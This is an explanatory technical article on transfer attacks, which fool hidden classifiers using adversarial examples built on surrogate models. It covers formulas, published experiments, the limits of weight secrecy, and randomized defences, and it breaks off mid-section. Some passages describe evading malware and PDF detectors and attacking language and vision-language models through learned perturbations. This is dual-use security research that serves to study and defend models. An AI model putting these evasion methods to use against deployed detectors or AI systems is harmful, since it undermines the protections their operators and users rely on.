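# Transfer attacks on hidden models, and why keeping weights and hyperparameters secret does not stop them

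## Background: adversarial examples, stand-in models and what a defender can hide

In a transfer attack, an attacker tries to fool one machine-learning model with an input prepared on another. The model under attack, called the target model, may sit behind a company's web interface or inside a sealed device, and the attacker may never see its code or weights. The attacker therefore prepares the input on a stand-in, called a surrogate model, that they own and can inspect, and then submits it to the target. The target often makes the same mistake as the surrogate. Researchers have known this since 2013. This matters because people who deploy models commonly hope that keeping a model's internals private makes it hard to attack.

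### How an attack works when nothing is secret

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, such as an image written out as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose it returns the correct label $y$. An adversarial example is a nearby input $x'$ on which the classifier goes wrong:

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

$\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the norm defines how to measure the change. The max norm ($p=\infty$) allows no single pixel value to change by more than $\epsilon$, while the Euclidean norm ($p=2$) allows one pixel to change a lot if the others hardly change. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, follows common practice and allows 16/255 under the max norm, so each colour value, on its scale of 0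 to 255, can shift by up to 16. The bound is a rough substitute for "a person would not mind the difference", and it can be a poor one outside images.

To find $x'$ the attacker has to know which way to push. A network's weights, written $\theta$, determine a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$. A developer training the model adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to drive the loss up. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction, since it records for every pixel how the loss responds to a small change there. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the signs of the gradient and spending the whole budget in one step:

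$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

They called this the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, it raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper "maxout" network to 89.4%, using a budget of 0.25. People can still read the digits with that much distortion.

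One step works only if the gradient at $x$ remains a fair guide across the whole budget. The iterated form takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ is a projection that moves any point outside the permitted region around the original $x$ back to the nearest point inside it. With the max norm, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

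Both formulas contain $\theta$, so an attacker who cannot read the target's weights cannot compute either of them for the target. This is largely why defenders hope secrecy will protect a model. A transfer attack instead computes the gradient with the surrogate's weights. This makes the attack less reliable against the target, and optimizing harder against the surrogate does not always help. When Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, as the surrogate, the ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images but another network, VGG-16, on only 36.5%. The one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The extra steps had evidently fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate.

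### Levels of access, and what counts as success

An attacker with white-box access can read the target's weights and compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the target's outputs. The term "black-box" covers two situations. In the first, the attacker can query the target before committing to an attack. The target may return a score for every label, which lets the attacker estimate which small changes help, or only the winning label, which makes the search slower. The attacker can also use these answers to train a surrogate. In the second, the attacker has no contact with the target until delivering the finished input. A claim that a defence "resists black-box attacks" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these situations the tests covered.

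A model's accuracy under attack can vary considerably with how much the attacker knows about it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks. On MNIST the corresponding figures were above 89% and above 95%. So hiding the weights did help, at least against the transfer attacks they tried.

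An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "speed limit 80" for a picture of a stop sign. To adapt the formulas for a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label and steps to lower the loss instead of raising it. Getting two models to agree on a particular wrong answer is harder than getting both to err, so the success rate for untargeted transfer is a poor predictor of the rate for targeted transfer.

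"Attack success rate" has more than one meaning. Wang and colleagues divide the number of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies by the number submitted. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a "fooling rate" whose denominator includes only the examples that fooled the surrogate. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images, 600 of them fool the surrogate, and 240 of those 600 also fool the target, but none of the other 400 do. The success rate is 24% by Wang and colleagues' definition, and the fooling rate is 40%. Neither formula subtracts the mistakes the target would have made on the original images, so it is worth checking whether a study includes a baseline with clean or randomly distorted inputs.

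### The first observations of transfer

Two groups reported the effect in 2013, with different motives. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) studied it as a computer security problem. Its targets were malicious-PDF detectors that counted how often each of roughly 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 of them. An attacker with perfect knowledge of a linear detector got past it almost every time after adding 5 to 10 keywords.

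They then tested an attacker who had no access to the weights or training data. The attacker still knew the features and the type of learning algorithm, and trained a surrogate on 100 files, a fifth of the size of the target's own training set. The malicious files evaded detection only slightly less often than under perfect knowledge. The surrogates did not copy the target's hyperparameters either. For support vector machines, one of the families tested, the team fixed the surrogates' regularisation setting at 100, while the reported targets with a non-linear kernel used 1. In the main runs the attacker labelled the 100 files by querying the target, but the files' true labels gave similar results because the target classified nearly all of them correctly. However, the surrogate's files came from the same collection as the target's, which is about as similar as public data can get.

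*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in a study of how neural networks behave. The researchers searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class, then tested the altered images on other networks. Their most telling experiment split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had hidden layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. The table gives the error rate on test images distorted to fool A. The size of a distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

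| Network receiving the images | Smallest distortion that fools A (about 0.06) | Same direction, enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| B: other layer sizes, same training half | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| C: same layer sizes, other training half | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

At the smallest distortion, transfer to C barely rises above the noise. This is weak evidence that C is safe, because a minimal perturbation stops just past A's decision boundary and can fall short of the boundary of a slightly different model. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations in the same direction, C failed on 43% of the images, although it shared no training data with A. Enlarged examples built on C transferred less well, fooling A on only 27%. All three models were small networks of the same general kind, tested on an easy task.

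Goodfellow and colleagues also found that different models often misclassify an adversarial example in the same way. They built adversarial examples on a maxout network and tested them on a much simpler softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, the softmax classifier's answer matched the maxout network's 84.6% of the time. Independent mistakes would coincide far less often, since there were ten possible digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the agreement to models learning similar functions when they learn the same task.

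An attacker can train a surrogate on their own data or on the target's answers. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes the first approach as relying partly on luck, whereas an attacker who trains the surrogate to mimic the target can improve the odds with effort.

### What a defender can hide, and what stays in view

"Keeping the model secret" can mean several things. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study that broke a series of published defences, says designers should state whether the attacker knows the architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data and any randomness used when the model answers, and whether the attacker can query the model. The table below adds hyperparameters, preprocessing and the existence of a defence to that list. Its last column gives the obvious way for an attacker to proceed without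 each item. How well that works has to be tested and varies by row.

| What the defender hides | What the attacker loses | What the attacker can try instead |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The target's gradients | Gradients of a surrogate |
| Architecture (the layout of layers) | The means to build a network of the same form | A public architecture, or several at once |
| Hyperparameters, such as learning rate and regularisation strength | The recipe for repeating the training run | Usual values for the task |
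| Training data | The examples that shaped the target | Other data for the same task |
| Preprocessing, such as resizing or compression | Control over the exact values that reach the model | A perturbation that survives the common variants |
| The presence of a defence | The chance to design an adaptive attack, one that takes the defence into account | Queries that might reveal one |
| A random draw at answering time | Knowledge of which model, transformation or noise will apply | A perturbation that works on average over likely draws |

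Four things are difficult to hide, and together they are roughly what an attacker needs to build a surrogate. The task is usually public, since a service that sorts spam or recognises faces has to advertise what it does. An attacker can usually get similar data too; Biggio and colleagues mention watching network traffic, or gathering spam and legitimate mail from another source. Many developers build on published pretrained networks, which an attacker can also download. Finally, a deployed model has to give its users answers, although the operator can reduce them to a bare label or limit their number.

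### Kerckhoffs's principle, and weights as a key

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed a version of this problem in military ciphers. He asked that a system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The key is the better thing to keep secret because it is small and its owner can change it quickly, while designs leak and are slow and expensive to replace.

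*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applies the related rule of open design to machine learning and calls the security gain from a secret design "quite limited". Some secrecy can still help. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which extends the same debate to AI, distinguishes obscurity as the main protection, which Kerckhoffs warned against, from obscurity as one measure among many.

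A network's weights could count as part of the design or as the key. One reason to treat them as the key is that nobody could guess them, since there are a great many and they depend on a random starting point. *Obfuscated Gradients* accepts that a defender might keep the weights secret, but says that any convincing test should give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

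*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, says that a legitimate secret must be one the defender can replace efficiently after a leak, and one about which an attacker with query access cannot extract any information. Weights do badly on both conditions. Retraining a large model is expensive, and the results of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that a retrained model inherits many of its predecessor's errors, so attacks built for the old model would still partly work. Every answer the model gives also depends on its weights and reveals a little about them. Weights also differ from a cipher key, which should be useless with even one bit wrong, because a surrogate that only resembles the target can be good enough to attack with.

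Some researchers have defended models with keys. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, propose a defence whose algorithm is public and whose protection rests on a secret key. They do not consider an attacker who knows the key. *Sitatapatra* (2019) embeds keys in the network itself to block transfer between copies. An attacker who obtains one protected system can still construct adversarial examples by observing its inputs and outputs, but according to the paper those examples do not transfer to a system with a different key. The paper also concedes that giving every cheap mass-market unit its own key would be impractical. A defender can also keep secret the random values drawn afresh for each answer, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts as long as the distribution they are drawn from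 is public.

Most deployed models have no such addition, and their operators just keep the weights secret. Whether that protects a model as well as a key would depends on how much less effective an attacker is without the weights, given knowledge of the task, some similar data and a surrogate. For digit classifiers in 2013, attacks were less effective without the weights, but 43% of the adversarial examples with enlarged perturbations still fooled a network that shared no training data with the surrogate, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

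## Theory: why an attack on one model works on another

For linear classifiers, we can calculate how much harm a transfer attack does with a few lines of algebra. The theory for neural networks mostly extends that algebra, but it must also explain why separately trained networks are similar enough for attacks to transfer between them.

### Two linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the surrogate gives a file $x$ the score $w \cdot x + b$ and the target gives it $w' \cdot x + b'$, where $b$ and $b'$ are constants. Both flag the file as malicious if the score is above zero. The attacker knows $w$ and can move the input by at most $\epsilon$ in the Euclidean norm. The move that lowers the surrogate's score the most is a step of length $\epsilon$ directly against $w$:

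$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The attacker then submits the altered file to the target, whose score changes by

$$w' \cdot \delta = -\epsilon\,\|w'\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w'$. The cosine is 1 if the two weight vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, the attack backfires and raises the target's score.

For example, suppose $\|w'\| = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.5$, and the target gives the original file a score of 0.6.

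| Cosine between $w$ and $w'$ | Drop in the target's score | Score after the attack | Budget that would bring the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as knowing $w'$) | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | None is large enough |

Not knowing the target's weights multiplies the budget the attacker needs by $1/\cos\theta$. The attacker needs about 1.1 times the white-box budget when the cosine is 0.9 and five times when it is 0.2, so in the second case an attack with a smaller budget fails. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their perturbations without changing the direction.

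A cosine of 0.2 is also much higher than chance. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the cosine between two random directions in 784 dimensions typically has a magnitude of around $1/\sqrt{784}$, or 0.036. This is why random noise of the same size does so little. The attacker doesn't need an accurate copy of $w'$ as long as the surrogate's weights point partly in the same direction.

With the max norm, the attacker shifts every input value by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight in the attacker's own model, and the target's score falls by $\epsilon \sum_i w'_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The drop therefore depends on how often the two models' weights agree in sign, with the target's larger weights counting for more. Both formulas are exact if the models are linear and the attacker can take the whole step. An attacker who can only add keywords to a PDF, for example, can't take the part of the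 step that would remove them.

### From linear models to networks

The score of a neural network bends as the input changes, so no single weight vector describes it. Over a short distance, though, it is nearly straight, and the gradient with respect to the input can stand in for the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, built their analysis on this approximation. They measured transfer by the loss that the target incurs on the attacked input. Write $g$ for the gradient of the target's loss at the original input and $\hat g$ for the surrogate's. For a Euclidean budget the target's loss rises by about

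$$\Delta \ell \;\approx\; \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\|\hat g\|} \;=\; \epsilon\,\|g\|\cos(\hat g, g) \;\le\; \epsilon\,\|g\| .$$

The bound on the right is the damage a white-box attacker would do. The gradient's size, $\|g\|$, depends only on the target and measures how sharply its loss changes under small perturbations. The cosine depends on both models and gives the fraction of the white-box damage that transfers.

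Demontis and colleagues added a third quantity that the formula leaves out, because the formula takes the surrogate as given. They imagined retraining the surrogate on fresh samples from the same source and measured how much its loss at a given point would vary:

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\ell^{\,2}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\ell\,\big]^2 ,$$

where the average runs over training samples. If $V$ is large, the surrogate's loss has bumps that come from its particular training data. An attack can climb one of those bumps and find that the target has nothing there. The ten-step attack on ResNet-50 that transferred poorly to VGG-16 may have gone wrong in this way.

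The team tested this on small models. The first task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The target learned from 5,900 images and the surrogate from a different 5,900 with their true labels, so the attacker never queried the target. The team trained linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and small neural networks, each in a heavily regularised and a lightly regularised version. For every type of model, the heavily regularised version had smaller input gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. It was also the better surrogate, with p-values below 0.01, which with ten repetitions requires the same winner in all ten. Cutting the surrogate's training set to a fifth made little difference. Across pairs of models, gradient cosine had a statistically significant positive correlation with the ratio of black-box to white-box error. A second task, detecting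 malicious Android apps, gave broadly the same results with attacks that added up to 30 features to an app.

The target's regularisation strength therefore affects how vulnerable it is, but these attackers did not have to know it. Strong regularisation was the better choice for the surrogate whatever the target used. Keeping that setting secret would have gained the defender little here, whereas choosing it well would have helped. (Matching the target's regularisation did matter in a different kind of attack that the team also studied, in which the attacker corrupts the training data.)

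The first-order formula has limits. A large budget can move the input outside the region where the loss is nearly linear. Gradient size only helps compare how easily models of the same type can be fooled. In the digit experiment, the lightly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no gradient, but attacks built on other models fooled them with small changes. In one tree, a node decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A black-box attacker also cannot measure the cosine, because that requires the target's gradient.

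The formula also assumes that the gradients of separately trained models line up at all, which is what most needs explaining. Recent theory often has to assume this too. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which attacks commercial models that read images and text, proves that one way of building the perturbation beats a simpler one on the unseen model. The proof covers a single gradient step and relies on an explicit assumption about the two models' gradients.

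### Fragile features that models share

One explanation for the alignment is that the models pick up the same patterns from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this precise for tasks with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

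$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has changed each input in the worst way the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label, but a small change to the input can flip it. For example, a faint texture might occur more often in pictures of cats, but an attacker can add it to a picture of a dog without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that flips those features for one network will flip them for the other.

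To check that such features exist and carry real information, the team built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat". They perturbed the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier identified it as a cat, then stored it with that label. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it from scratch, and tested the network on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

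| Training set | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on real restricted-ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the bottom row, a fixed rule gave each class a new label, so every dog was labeled "cat". A network that had learned what dogs look like to people would have called the real dogs in the test set cats and scored close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy must come from something in the small perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of the new class.

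To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues made the fixed-rule training set with a ResNet-50, used it to train five other architectures, and tested them on real images. When the same architectures were trained normally, ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the ones that had scored higher on that test. Their account predicts this, because an architecture that easily learns ResNet-50's fragile features should also share its weaknesses. However, five architectures is a small sample, and some other similarity to ResNet-50 could have raised both the test scores and the transfer rates.

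Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. Gabriel Goh argued that the perturbations might leak a little robust information about the new class, and found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version. Leakage is a weaker objection to the fixed-rule version, where the visible content of the images pulls the network towards wrong answers. Goh also pointed out that the formal definition allows a "non-robust feature" to be a robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definitions are looser than their experiments. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but do not transfer, and found that he could not train a good classifier on them. Ilyas and colleagues agree that some adversarial examples are therefore just quirks of one network, but they count his result in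 favour of their explanation of transfer, since the perturbations without useful features were also the ones that did not transfer. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the groups that began as sceptics replicated and largely extended the findings.

Later work on adversarially trained models is harder to fit into this theory. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than attacks built on ordinary ones. One would expect the opposite, because adversarial training pushes a network to stop relying on fragile features. The paper suggests that these surrogates concentrate on parts of the image that are meaningful to people, which most models use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to under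 attack. The similarity was near zero for any pair that included an ordinary classifier and consistently positive between two adversarially trained ones, and transfer followed the same pattern. The two papers disagree about whether attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates also work well on ordinary targets, possibly in part because they used different attacks.

A broader version of the shared-features account can accommodate at least some of this. Adversarially trained networks still have features that an attacker can flip. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way got more than half of the images wrong under their strongest attack. Transfer seems to require that both models rely on a feature and that the budget is large enough to flip it, whether or not a person would recognise the feature. The success of adversarially trained surrogates also fits Demontis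 and colleagues' finding that attacks made on smoother surrogates transfer better. But the broader version makes weaker predictions than the original, because it no longer singles out fragile features as the cause.

### The same function with different weights

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, approached the question from the other end. They took two networks that give the same answer to every input and asked which attacks would carry over if the networks differed only on the inside. Their first network turns an input into a list of $H$ internal numbers, the representation $\phi(x)$, and then takes a weighted sum:

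$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

The second network scrambles the representation with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts the final weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w .$$

Now let the attacker add a perturbation $\delta$ to the input. The scrambling cancels out:

$$\tilde f(x+\delta) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = w\cdot\phi(x+\delta) = f(x+\delta).$$

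Every attack on the input therefore does exactly the same harm to both networks, however different their weights look. Suppose instead that the attacker could add a perturbation $\delta$ directly to the representation. The first network's output would change by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second network's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. These are equal for every possible $\delta$ only if $Q^{\top}w = w$, which means that the scrambling leaves the final weights unchanged. For example, let $w = (1, 0)$ and let $Q$ be a quarter turn. The best internal attack on the first network pushes along $w$, but it has no effect on the second network because $Q$ turns the push perpendicular to $w$.

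If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the fraction of the harm that carries over is again a cosine, now between $w$ and $Qw$. This cosine has mean zero and variance $1/H$, and the probability that its absolute value reaches $t$ is at most $2\exp(-(H-1)t^2/2)$. With 512 internal dimensions, its absolute value averages about 0.035 and has a chance below one in 10,000 of reaching 0.2.

They tested the idea on ten ResNet18 image classifiers that had the same architecture and differed only in the random seed used for training. Each reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign all of them to a chosen second class. They built each perturbation on one, three, five or seven of the networks and then tried it on others. Perturbations of the input worked about as well on the new networks as on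 the ones used to build them, or slightly worse. Perturbations of an internal layer worked on the networks used to build them but mostly failed on the others. The main exception was the earliest layer they tried, where the networks' representations may still have been similar. Making the internal perturbations larger, or building them on more networks, did not help them transfer.

This is an easy setting for input attacks because all ten networks had the same architecture and training task. The max-norm budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If those refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, even the smallest is about four times the usual 16/255. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the contrast between the two kinds of attack than for how often a realistic transfer attack succeeds.

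Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models. Their internal attack was a sequence of 80 learned vectors placed in front of the vectors that represent the user's text. It almost never transferred between independently developed models, whose representations of the same text had an average cosine below 0.05, but it did transfer among 13 variants fine-tuned from one Llama 3 model, where the cosine was above 0.9. Another standard similarity measure was less informative, reaching 0.99 for some of the independent pairs. They use the same distinction to explain why image attacks had failed to transfer between vision-language models, arguing that such models treat a picture more like an internal perturbation than an input. Their algebra does not support that step, because a picture is part of the input and two models that computed the same function would be vulnerable to the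 same image attacks.

The derivation requires the two networks to compute exactly the same function, and the result about random rotations requires them to differ only by such a rotation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ in other ways. The argument about input attacks applies well beyond rotations, because the condition that makes $x'$ an adversarial example, $f(x') \neq y$ within the budget, depends only on the function $f$ and not on the weights that compute it. A developer could shuffle the network's hidden units, or replace it with a different program that gives the same answers, and every adversarial example would still work. Keeping the weights secret makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not reduce their number. The same is true of hyperparameters, because they influence the function that training produces, but hiding them does not change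 that function afterwards.

A real attacker's surrogate only approximates the target's function. Suppose the two models' scores differ by at most $\eta$ at every point within the budget. Then an attack that pushes the surrogate's score from positive to below $-\eta$ must also push the target's score below zero. The attacker needs no information about the target's weights as long as the surrogate is this close. Closeness at every point within the budget is a strong assumption, because two classifiers can agree on all ordinary inputs and still disagree on the strange ones where adversarial examples lie.

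### How much two models share, and when they share nothing

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the agreement in that region directly. Attackers usually follow the gradient, but many other directions may also work. The team looked for sets of perturbations at right angles to each other that each raise the loss by at least $\gamma$, which stands for the rise needed to cause a mistake. A step along the gradient $g$ would raise the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|$. If a mistake needs only a fraction $\alpha = \gamma / (\epsilon\|g\|)$ of that, the largest possible set contains

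$$k = \min\big(\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor,\; d\big)$$

directions, where $d$ is the number of input values. When a fifth of the maximum rise is enough, there are 25 such directions.

On MNIST, with small fully connected networks and a Euclidean budget of 5, they found an average of 44 such directions per image on the source network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Of random perturbations of the same size drawn from the space spanned by the directions, 99% fooled the source network and 89% fooled the second. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, they found an average of only 15 directions on the source, of which 2 transferred. A budget of 5 is large. It amounts to a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel, nearly double the enlarged perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues.

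They also measured how far an image has to move to cross each model's decision boundary. In the direction of an attack on a surrogate neural network, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was another 0.32 away. When the second network was adversarially trained, this gap was 0.63. An attacker who moves the image somewhat further than is needed to cross the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross both. For most pairs of models they tried, the gap was smaller than the distance from the image to the surrogate's boundary, but it was much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine.

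An attacker sometimes needs only data for the task, not a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the training images of 3s and of 7s, then moved each test image in the direction from its own class average to the other. With perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 4, which left the digits readable to people, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a deep network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

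They also proved a condition under which this must work, for classifiers of the form $w\cdot\phi(x)+b$, the same layout as in Gupta and colleagues' derivation. Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class averages after the mapping $\phi$, and let $\Delta$ be the cosine between $w$ and $\delta_\phi$. Moving the input by $r$ changes its representation by

$$\phi(x+r)-\phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp},$$

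with $\alpha$ now standing for the part along the difference in averages and $\beta$ for the part at right angles to it. The attack fools the classifier with non-zero probability if $\Delta$ is much larger than the classifier's error rate and

$$\mathbb{E}(-y\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big(|\beta|\big).$$

The condition requires that moving an input towards the other class also moves its representation inside the model mostly towards that class. The linear, quadratic and deep models met this condition. The convolutional network did not, although the attack still fooled it on 24% of the images. The theorem guarantees only a "non-zero probability" of transfer, so the measured accuracies are stronger evidence.

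Two accurate but vulnerable models for the same task do not always share adversarial examples, as Tramèr and colleagues showed by constructing a case where they do not. They started with a linear and a quadratic classifier that told images of 3s from 7s, both with more than 98% accuracy, and found that over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. Then they added a mark to two pixels in the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, so the sign of their product identified the digit. A quadratic classifier can multiply pixels together and learns to use the mark, while a linear one cannot and goes on using the shape of the digit. Both models remained easy to fool, but standard gradient attacks fooled only the linear model, and tampering with the signs of the two centre pixels fooled only the quadratic one.

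The shared-features account predicts this result, since the two models had no fragile feature in common. The images were artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves this way. Still, the example disproves the general claim that attacks transfer between any two models that are both accurate and vulnerable. A transfer attack may therefore fail because of the choice of surrogate, in which case the failure reveals little about the target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that success against programs that spot faked images also depended on the pairing of source and target, and that the best pairings differed between attacks.

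Training a model to use unusual features may not protect it from transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues consider two models that each see a different half of the input values, so an attack tailored to one has no effect on the other. They expect that a surrogate trained on all the values would yield attacks that work on both. In the example with the marked digits, an attacker who combined the two perturbations fooled both classifiers without knowing which was the target.

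## Theory: what secrecy and randomness can guarantee

An attacker who cannot see the target's weights has a fair idea of what kind of model it is but does not know which one. A defender can create the same uncertainty on purpose by keeping several models and picking one at random for each answer. We can treat both situations as a game in which the defender draws a model and the attacker has to act without knowing which one was drawn.

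### A random draw the attacker cannot see

Suppose the defender owns models $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and uses model $i$ with probability $q_i$. The attacker knows every model and every probability but not the outcome of the draw. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, make the same assumption, giving the attacker full white-box access to everything except the randomness. The attacker commits to one perturbation $\delta$ within the budget. It succeeds if the draw lands on a model that it fools, so its success probability is the total probability of those models:

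$$P(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. If there are five equally likely models and one perturbation fools four of them, the attack succeeds 80% of the time. Having more models does not help by itself, because a perturbation that fools 800,000 of a million equally likely models also succeeds 80% of the time.

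If the defender makes a new random draw for every attempt, the attacker can send the same input again. When each attempt fails with probability 0.2, three attempts all fail with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$, so at least one succeeds with probability 99.2%. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. It matters most when the attacker can easily make many attempts and needs only one success, as when trying to get a malicious file past a filter.

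If the defender draws one model and keeps it, the same input always produces the same answer, so trying it three times succeeds no more often than trying it once. But the attacker can now learn from a failed attempt. In the example, the attacker learns that the target is the fifth model, and if some other perturbation fools that model, the second attempt is certain to work. A perturbation that has worked once will also keep working.

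A network with hidden weights is a random draw that the defender keeps. Training starts from random values, so the finished network is one of many that the same recipe could have produced. An attacker who knows the recipe and has similar data can train more networks from roughly the same distribution, build a perturbation using some of them, and test it on the rest. The share of those test networks that it fools estimates its chance of fooling the target. If the hyperparameters are also secret, the attacker can vary them over the usual range, but the estimate is then only as good as the guess about that range.

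### Attacking a whole class of models

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, studied an attacker who never queries the target. This attacker knows only a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that contains the target, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. The attacker trains two networks against each other. A generator $g$ perturbs each input within the budget, with the help of some random numbers $z$, while a classifier $f$ from the class learns to label the perturbed inputs correctly:

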